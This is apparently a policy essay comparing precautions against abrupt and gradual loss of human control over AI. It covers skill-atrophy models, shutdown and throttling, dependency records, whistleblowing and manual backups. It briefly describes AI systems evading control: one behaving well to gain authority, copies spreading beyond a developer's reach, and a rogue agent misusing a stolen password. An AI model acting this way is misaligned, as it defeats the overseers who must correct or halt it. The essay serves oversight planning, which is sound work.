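By December 2026 researchers had built computer models of parts of the problem. The most detailed deals with people losing the skills that they hand over to machines. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe human skill with one number, *H*, and the share of work delegated to AI with another, *D*, both between 0 and 1. Their equation for skill is:

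d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning, which happens only on the work people still do and is slow when they have little skill left. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. Another equation makes people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating.

Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget from four earlier studies. In one, experienced doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks found 21 percent fewer growths when they worked without it. In another, 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness after careers spent with autopilots. The estimates imply that if they delegated everything, the doctors would lose half their skill in about 35 weeks and the pilots in about 29 years. The right interval between checks therefore varies widely by profession.

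The model connects gradual and abrupt loss of control, because a small improvement in AI can cause a large loss of human skill. When AI is 80 percent as capable as a human expert, people in the simulations keep more than 80 percent of their skill. At 85 percent they keep about 59 percent, and at 90 percent only 16 percent. Recovery from very low skill takes extremely long, even if the AI disappears.

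The evidence for the sharp threshold is much weaker than the evidence that unused skills fade. Each of the four studies supplied one measurement, and one adjustable number can always be set to match one measurement, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation. The fit was good, but much else changed in schools over those years, including closures during the pandemic. By their own measure, based on exams and coding tests, GPT-4 had already crossed the threshold in March 2023. Doctors and lawyers did not lose the ability to do their jobs, though the model describes where skills end up, not how quickly they get there.

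Park and colleagues' most practical finding is that people keep far more skill if they must do 20 percent of tasks without AI. In the basic equation, if people delegate the other 80 percent, learning balances forgetting when skill, *H*, is about 1 − 4*β*/*α*. The rule therefore preserves skill only if the learning rate, *α*, is more than four times the forgetting rate, *β*. Their best estimates for school mathematics are 0.013 and 0.004, a ratio of just over three, at which nearly all the skill disappears. At the top of their range for learning, 0.038, people would keep about 58 percent. Their full simulations are more favourable because they assume that AI can do only about 70 percent of tasks. A planner could use this result without believing the model, by measuring how fast staff in a given job learn and forget before setting a quota of practice.

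Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, models governments that keep reacting to visible crises. Each emergency takes money and experts away from prevention, and officials lose the ability to question AI's decisions, so they delegate more. In his simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with common remedies such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures depend heavily on his assumptions about a world that does not exist yet, especially that institutions will keep rewarding attention to crises.

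His argument matters for the worked example even if the dates are wrong. A government may fund crisis options and tracking equally, then move the tracking staff to the first emergency and never move them back. Sahoo proposes prevention budgets that cannot be spent on emergencies and that only a supermajority can change. Such a rule would help keep a mixture from becoming crisis options only, but it would also prevent a government from moving money when an emergency was more important.

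*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates adaptive delegation, in which an organisation gives an AI system less authority when its behaviour deteriorates and more when the evidence improves. The organisation intervened more often when the simulated AI was degraded and less often when it was reliable. This works as long as the evidence reflects what the AI is doing, but a system that behaved well in order to gain authority would be given more of it.

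None of these models appears to compare crisis options with tracking and limits under both abrupt and gradual loss of control. Chin's flowchart of the route to gradual loss shows how one event leads to another, but it cannot be used to calculate how much a precaution would help. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites a model of self-improving AI that excludes all outside disruptions except limited resources, so it cannot be used to test a halt. To do for AI what RAND did for the water agency, an analyst would have to combine models like these and add the decisions of companies and governments.

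### Hidden probabilities

A robust plan is supposed to do well across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask how anyone can call one range wider than another without assigning probabilities to the futures in them. If analysts count the futures in which a plan succeeds, they treat each future as equally likely, which is a claim about probability. The operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and his colleagues acknowledged in 1972 that their measure of robustness was equivalent to assuming that all futures are equally likely.

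Suppose analysts generate futures in which loss of control takes between 1 and 120 months, and they call anything up to six months abrupt. If the computer spaces the durations evenly, about 4 percent of the futures are abrupt. If it spaces them by ratio, so that going from 1 month to 2 counts as much as going from 60 to 120, about 37 percent are. A strategy of tracking and limits alone would look very robust in the first set and much less so in the second, even though the evidence about AI is the same in both.

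Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply for cases in which analysts vary the probabilities instead of the futures. Perhaps the evidence is too poor for any single set of probabilities to be correct. A count of the sets that favour a plan would then measure the plan's support but would not itself be a probability, because a probability needs exactly one of the alternatives to be true. They are not sure that this will persuade people, because practitioners often speak of "unknown" probabilities, which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply fails when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

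A planner can avoid much of the difficulty by not counting futures. In the worked example, the useful result was that the mixture is best when the probability of abrupt loss is between 0.3 and 0.7, and no one had to choose a probability to find that range. Lempert has written that the method does not determine the best strategy, but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. The terrorism insurance study reduced its problem in this way. The choice of futures still affects which weaknesses analysts discover, so they should repeat the search with the futures spaced differently and report whether the answer changes.

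### Why settle for "good enough"

Robust decision making usually looks for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend this aim in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, arguing that trying to maximise expected value can be self-deceptive when nobody knows the odds. A critic can accept that and still ask why planners shouldn't instead choose the plan that is best in the most futures, which is the kind of rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966.

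Mogensen and Thorstad answer with a comparison to elections. They picture a committee in which each member believes one of the sets of odds that the evidence allows. Under Starr's rule, each member votes for a single favourite. If 60 percent prefer a mixed climate policy and 40 percent prefer a tax, the mixture wins. But if the mixture is split into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may divide 30–30 and the tax wins, although nobody has changed their mind. If members instead approve every plan they find good enough, most supporters of one mixture will approve of the other, and the split does not hand the tax a win. This problem can easily arise in policy planning, because anyone can turn one plan into ten by varying a detail such as the date of the inspections.

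The defence works only if "good enough" means a fixed level. Robust decision making often uses regret instead, which depends on what other options are available. Among the two pure strategies and the half-funded mixture, the mixture has the smallest largest regret, at 40. Suppose we add a lavish crisis programme that takes money from everything else, with a loss of 0 under abrupt loss of control and 95 under gradual loss of control. The best possible result in the abrupt case is now 0, so the mixture's largest regret rises to 70. The recommendation switches to crisis options only, whose largest regret is still 50, even though the new programme itself is not chosen.

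Lempert and his colleagues have defended judging options by regret because decision-makers want to choose something that won't look foolish later compared with the alternatives. That is a fair description of officials, but Mogensen and Thorstad give a good reason to prefer judging options against a fixed level when a catastrophe is possible. People would call runaway warming that made the planet uninhabitable a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have prevented it, and the same is true of permanent loss of control over AI.

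Using a fixed level means someone has to choose it. If the government accepts losses of up to 50, the fully funded mixture passes in both futures and the half-funded one in neither. If it accepts losses of up to 75, both mixtures pass. Parliament could debate the limit in public, which is harder to do with a regret calculation. If several plans pass, officials can still choose the best of them, so a "good enough" standard doesn't oblige them to take a worse plan when a better one costs the same.

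Mogensen and Thorstad consider the matter unsettled, and regard other voting methods, which need no standard of "good enough", as the strongest obstacle to their defence. There is also little evidence that robust decision making produces better results over the long run, since planners have used it mainly for policies whose effects take decades to appear. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, lists a more extensive evaluation of its effectiveness among the remaining tasks. Delegation to AI could provide some of that evidence sooner, since the benefits agency would know within a year whether its trigger had gone off in time to train more reviewers.

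## Which investments hold up under both pictures

Nobody has yet simulated abrupt and gradual loss of control side by side, so planners have to compare precautions by judgement. The table gives these judgements for the nine cases. Mixed loss means a slow erosion of control that ends in a sudden collapse.

| Precaution | What it needs | What triggers it | Abrupt loss | Gradual loss | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
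| Persuading leaders (2026 campaign) | Confidence that rivals will slow too | A frightening incident or leak | Strong if a few people decide in time | Weak, because too many people make the decisions | Useful in calm years, to pass rules that last |
| Crisis exercises (RAND) | People who fix the gaps that players find | A scheduled session | Good at finding gaps | Poor, since play starts with a crisis | Better if designers vary how far society depends on AI |
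| Technical means to halt | Control over every copy | An order | Good until copies spread | Little, except by slowing AI | Costlier to use each year |
| Companies' own halts | Alarms that staff believe; a list of copies | An alarm, or a rule that doubt means pausing | Fast execution, late detection | Some, as in Anthropic's April freeze | Cheap only while other models can take over |
| Shutdown laws (US bills) | Clear terms and prompt reports | An incident or an impending catastrophe | Useful if evidence arrives in time | Almost none | Depends on rules about backups |
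| Precommitted thresholds (Anthropic's pledge) | An outside judge, a penalty and rules for rivals | A measured level | Some, as when OpenAI slowed Astra | Good fit, but easy to withdraw | Can force action before dependence grows |
| Measuring delegation (Anthropic's index) | Stable scoring and an agreed response | The calendar | Little, except for AI research | Good warning, no protection | Shows when halts are getting costlier |
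| Limits on what AI may decide | Reviewers with enough time | A proposed new use | Reduces what a faulty system can reach | Best fit, but competition erodes it | Preserves skills that people need in a halt |
| Planning for many futures | A fixed standard and full funding | A signpost | Only if the crisis option is ready | Good fit | Designed for this, but little tested |

These ratings are provisional because most of the evidence comes from one year, two companies and the US government. Most precautions against abrupt loss of control take effect only after a triggering event, and in 2026 people often recognised that event late. Precautions against gradual loss mostly follow a schedule and work only while people keep to it. The most promising investments are therefore those that are already useful before anything triggers them.

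### Dependence raises the cost of a halt

Halting an AI system causes little disruption while few people rely on it, which is why the halts of 2026 caused so little. OpenAI's July halt stopped a model it had never released, and Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was halted. Neither case shows how disruptive it would be to stop a model that hospitals and banks had built their work around for five years.

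The Pentagon's attempt to give up Claude is better evidence. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology but allowed six months to phase out existing deployments, according to a summary by the law firm Taft, *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. Anthropic had won its $200 million defence contract only the previous July, but Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Claude was already widespread in military and national security systems. Users estimated that replacing Claude throughout their work could take up to 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* (2026).

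Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Recertifying systems could also take months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). An IT contractor told the newspaper that career IT staff hated the order to drop Claude because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some users delayed the switch, and others prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end.

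These estimates come largely from people who liked Claude and may have exaggerated. Rival models were available, and the dispute concerned contract terms, not an attack by the model. In a real emergency, officers would presumably disconnect the model the same day and accept the disruption. The estimates suggest how long that disruption might last. Halting every frontier model would be harder, because users would have nothing comparable to switch to.

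An emergency order could do the most harm to smaller private firms, which are least able to cope with it. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that large companies can afford to use several models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites cost estimates for another sudden failure, a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024. The update crashed computers running Microsoft Windows, and technicians had to repair them by hand. The estimated cost was more than $5 billion for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. An AI halt would leave computers working, but it could last much longer.

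Such costs raise the probability of danger needed to justify an emergency halt. Suppose a dangerous AI system would do $500 billion of damage and a halt would prevent all of it. Officials who weigh the cost of the halt against that damage should order it only if the probability that the system is dangerous exceeds the cost divided by $500 billion.

| Situation | Cost of acting | How likely the danger must be |
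|---|---|---|
| A halt costs as much as the CrowdStrike failure | $13 billion | 3% |
| Dependence makes it ten times as costly | $130 billion | 26% |
| The same, but backups halve the cost | $65 billion | 13% |
| Officials slow the system instead, which costs a fifth as much as a halt without backups and prevents half of the damage | $26 billion | 10% |

Apart from the CrowdStrike estimate, the figures are invented. A permanent loss of control would be far worse than $500 billion in damage and would justify a halt on much weaker evidence. Growing dependence increases both the cost of halting a faulty system and the damage the system can do. If both grew at the same rate, the probability needed to justify a halt would not change. But the cost of a halt is certain and immediate and has obvious victims, while the damage is a forecast that the developer will probably dispute. Officials are therefore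 likely to hesitate more as dependence grows, even if the required probability stays the same.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to a pandemic to explain why waiting for better evidence can be a mistake. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may achieve little by the time they know more. When harm spreads from one system to the next, the damage from delay often multiplies, while the downsides of acting early often only add up. This is a good argument for preparing early, but a weaker one for halting a widely used system early, because a halt can be expensive from the first day.

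### Slowing a system as well as stopping it

A tested means of halting AI systems protects against abrupt loss of control if it reaches every copy. It is useful more often if it can also slow systems down, because officials can justify slowing a system on weaker evidence than halting it. Jackson recommends rate limits, which cap how much an AI agent can do in a given time. If an agent that should order one spare part starts ordering thousands, a limit of 50 orders an hour means that staff who notice after two hours have at most 100 orders to cancel.

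A throttle can also help against gradual loss. An organisation that ran its AI at half speed for one week a year would find out which departments could no longer cope with less of it. The drill would disrupt some work, but it would measure dependence directly and also test the controls.

Few organisations could run such a drill today. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks sells data security products and gains from alarming figures, but even half that share would leave many firms without a tested way to stop their agents.

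Many customers share a data centre, and Jackson notes that operators would find it difficult to tell which customer's AI was misbehaving. If they couldn't tell, they might have to disconnect everyone. Emergency responders may clearly have legal authority to cut the power to a burning building, but that authority is much less certain when the building might house a harmful AI agent. Local officials could end up negotiating with several parties while the damage spreads.

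Throttling fails when an AI system can cause severe harm with little computing power. For example, an agent that has already stolen a password needs only a moment to use it. Halting fails when copies run beyond the developer's reach, or when a halt has become so expensive that nobody will order it. Because a partial halt achieves so little, the ability to halt AI systems is one of the investments that a government should finish before starting another.

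### Knowing where AI runs and who relies on it

In a crisis, officials need to know which large computing clusters exist, who operates them and whom to call. The sites change slowly, so a government could record them once and update the list when someone builds or sells a site. The programs running there change by the hour, so a central record of them would soon be out of date. It would be better to require each operator to produce a current list of its largest workloads on demand, for example within an hour.

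This information helps much less against gradual loss, since governments can't tell from a cluster's location whether a clerk or an AI agent decides a claim. For gradual loss, they need a list of dependencies on AI. Guccione advises companies to record which AI models their critical processes use, who provides them, and what data and systems they connect to. A health ministry that combined such lists might discover that most hospitals in one region relied on the same model. It would then know what halting that model would interrupt, and could ask some of the hospitals to change supplier before a crisis.

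Neither list covers small systems. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, on laptops and across networks. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down", she said. A list of a country's most important computing sites would also attract spies and saboteurs, so it would need strong protection.

### Hearing about problems early

Incident reports protect against abrupt loss only if they arrive before the incident is over. Tips from the public could add to these reports. Jackson proposes a version of "See Something, Say Something", the US campaign that asked people to report possible terrorism, though he acknowledges that the campaign's tips had limited accuracy. He also suggests that customers who share a data centre warn one another, since one customer's misbehaving AI may disturb the others.

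When delegation to AI goes well, it produces no incidents to report, so incident reporting can miss gradual loss of control. It would reveal more if organisations also had to declare when they tried and failed to work without an AI system. For example, a bank that could not process loans during a two-day outage of its AI system has lost an important ability, even if no customer complained.

Reporting fails when companies don't notice what their systems are doing, when they fear that a report will lead to lawsuits, or when nobody acts on the reports. Kolt and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act already requires records and incident reports for some high-risk systems, but that it is still difficult to interpret the information and decide whether to act on it.

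Whistleblower protection can help reveal some of the dangers that companies would rather not report. If 50 employees know about a danger and each independently has a 5 percent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, that chance falls to 23 percent. Protection that raised each person's chance of speaking out to 15 percent would increase the chance that at least one does to 56 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since real employees influence one another, but automation does reduce the number of possible witnesses.

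Whistleblower protection would be useful in both cases. Before an abrupt loss of control, an engineer might report that managers had ignored an alarm. During a gradual loss, a claims reviewer might report that she signs 500 decisions a day without reading them. Protection does little in a crisis that lasts hours, and it fails if the person who receives the complaint has no power to act. But it costs very little, so it can be worthwhile even if it rarely makes a difference.

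### Letting outsiders check

Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems and staff can test its shutdown procedure now and check every year whether employees can still correct the AI. Few other investments address both abrupt and gradual loss of control so directly. Evaluating one company properly is useful even if others refuse access.

Evaluators' access can still achieve little, because the company may end it, remove the most important evidence from the published findings, or ignore the conclusions. The number of evaluators is also a limit. If 500 evaluators could each examine ten organisations a year, they would reach 5 percent of 100,000 organisations that rely on AI. Choosing organisations at random would at least give all of them a reason to prepare.

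Kolt and colleagues argue that manual oversight may not keep pace and that automated evaluation may become necessary despite its risks. Evaluators could limit those risks by letting AI search for faults while people decide what to test and check a sample of the results by hand.

### Keeping essential services running without AI

Jackson advises infrastructure operators to stay able to return to older or manual methods, and to maintain other ways to communicate. He warns that if engineers redesign a system so that it cannot work at all without AI, failures will be extremely hard to deal with. Similarly, someone who lets an AI agent manage her money can keep a separate account that the agent cannot touch, so she can pay her bills while she sorts out its mistakes.

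This capacity makes a halt less disruptive, and it helps against gradual loss of control by keeping people who know how to do the work. It also helps after an attack, whoever was responsible. Players in RAND's exercises found it hard to choose a response before they knew who had attacked, but a hospital that can work from paper records can keep operating in the meantime.

The main objection to having people keep doing some of the work is cost. Suppose a benefits claim costs $100 when people handle it and $20 when AI does, and an agency has people handle a fifth of the claims. The average cost is $36, which is $16 more than with full automation but $64 less than with none. If the price of AI falls to $2 a claim, the extra cost rises only to about $20. But the average cost is then nearly eleven times the price of AI, and a finance director will find it much harder to defend.

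Staff who normally handle a fifth of the claims can handle only about that share in an emergency, or somewhat more with overtime, so the agency also needs to decide beforehand which payments come first. The backup will fail if staff practise only on easy cases, or if the manual method depends on the same supplier or network as the AI. It offers little protection against a hostile system that also attacks the manual services.

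Companies may underinvest in backups even when they are worth having. Jackson cites research done after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that firms might hesitate to protect themselves if a careless neighbour could still bring them down. Industry-wide rules would reduce this problem, as would lower insurance premiums for firms with working backups. Keeping services running without AI is probably the strongest of the six investments. It partly works even when incomplete and makes a halt easier to order, though carrying out the halt requires other means.

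### RAND's Rideout and resilience strategies

Two RAND papers from 2026 look for strategies that don't depend on predicting the course of AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) deals with rivalry between countries. If leaders expect the first country to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they may start an all-out race, which could lead to conflict. The strategy draws on the Cold War idea that a country able to survive a nuclear first strike and still retaliate has less reason to launch at the first warning. Similarly, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster in the race "regardless of the course it takes" and keep options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

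Jackson calls his resilience strategy a companion to Rideout, for the long period after somebody has built advanced AI and countries are using it. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that "normal accidents" are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time or spare capacity to correct errors. One failure might start a fire while another silences the alarm. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, because engineers are adding fast, unpredictable software to already complicated systems. Prevention alone will not be enough, so countries that recover well will have an advantage.

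He illustrates this with a country that builds advanced AI first and a runner-up whose accidents cost 5 percent less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year. Accidents cost the first country 95 a year, leaving a net gain of 5, and cost the runner-up 90.25, leaving 9.75. After a five-year head start, the first country is 25 ahead, and the runner-up catches up in a little over five more years.

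The result depends heavily on accidents costing almost as much as AI brings in. If accidents cost the winner only 20 a year, it gains 80 a year and the runner-up gains 81, so the runner-up would need 400 years to catch up. Resilience may still be worth paying for, but the competitive advantage it gives matters most in bad futures. Jackson makes the same point about his four scenarios, which range from a large net benefit to a large net cost.

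His measure is a more serious problem for gradual loss. He counts a future as good when benefits greatly exceed the cost of accidents. The insurance company whose agents took over most of its decisions would fit his best scenario, since profits rose and nobody was hurt. His argument gives it the least reason to keep staff who can work without AI, even though it may need them most. He also deliberately leaves out the most extreme outcomes, such as extinction, although he suggests that early resilience measures might have some value there too.

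Rideout offers little protection against gradual loss of control within a country, but it could make a halt easier to agree on. Leaders who believe they can survive a rival reaching AGI first have less to fear from slowing down. Unlike the plan by Dan Hendrycks and others, rideout also doesn't rely on threats of sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that such threats aren't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would also probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack.

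The two RAND strategies also use resilience to protect different things. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to withstand disruption, while Jackson mostly wants society to withstand failures of AI. These aims can conflict because spare data centres and backup power that protect an AI system from foreign sabotage also create more places where its owner must be able to switch it off. A government that pays for the spare sites should therefore require a working shutdown procedure at each one.

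### Emergency powers and the concentration of control

A power to stop AI systems could itself become dangerous. The Pentagon dispute gives reason for concern, although it involved supply rules, not an emergency shutdown. When Anthropic refused to remove limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". The government can reasonably claim that elected leaders, not companies, should set military policy. But an official with a shutdown power could also use it to punish a developer for limiting what AI may do.

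In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota take seriously both rogue AI and the risk that one faction will control advanced AI. They report on a workshop that a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government held in March 2025 with about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. They recommend checks that prevent one faction from gaining such control within a company, a country or the world. In one of their scenarios, a single company or government controls a superintelligence that obeys it perfectly, so people in general have lost control even though the AI has not escaped.

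An emergency makes this harder to avoid. Some of Predd and colleagues' players were ready to bypass normal procedures even in an exercise. The best response is to separate the power to stop an AI system from the power to use it. An official who can only slow or halt a model gains much less than one who can also take over its computing power, as the president does in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. An official could still help a favoured company by halting only its rivals' models, so an order should apply to every model that poses the same danger.

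The time limits and written reasons that the FRONTIER Act requires would provide further protection, as would early court review. These safeguards might delay a response, but not by much if developers already pause automatically when they cannot clear an alarm. Backup capacity has the advantage of spreading power instead of concentrating it, since thousands of organisations would each keep some ability to act for themselves.

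### Whether the gradual picture makes people complacent

People who fear abrupt loss of control sometimes object to the political effect of warning about gradual loss. Many people believe that superintelligence is impossible or cannot arrive within a few years, and that there will be time to solve problems as they appear because whatever happens later will grow out of what people do now. A warning about gradual loss fits this belief, so listeners may accept the warning and still tolerate unlimited AI development at whatever pace the technology allows.

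The objection identifies a real danger, because a parliament that has passed a law on human review may feel that it has dealt with AI. But a gradual loss of control doesn't necessarily leave people plenty of time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose the means to correct problems as they hand over their work. A halt also becomes more disruptive over time, so someone who expects a slow loss should want a tested shutdown procedure now, before using it becomes too disruptive.

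One of Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenarios for 2030 combines the two dangers. In it, AI is widely used but not yet superintelligent, people are losing influence, and a single breakthrough could lead to a sudden jump. The suggested responses include both limits on adoption and ways to slow or pause development.

The scenario also shows that this would be difficult, because a country that adopts too little AI could fall behind economically and militarily, and one that adopts too much could become vulnerable or lose human control. A country may be unable to avoid both risks alone because its competitors face the same pressure, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that countries agree on limits. Until they do, a government could at least fund backup staff and shutdown drills from the same budget, and have one minister report on the staff and on whether the latest drill worked.
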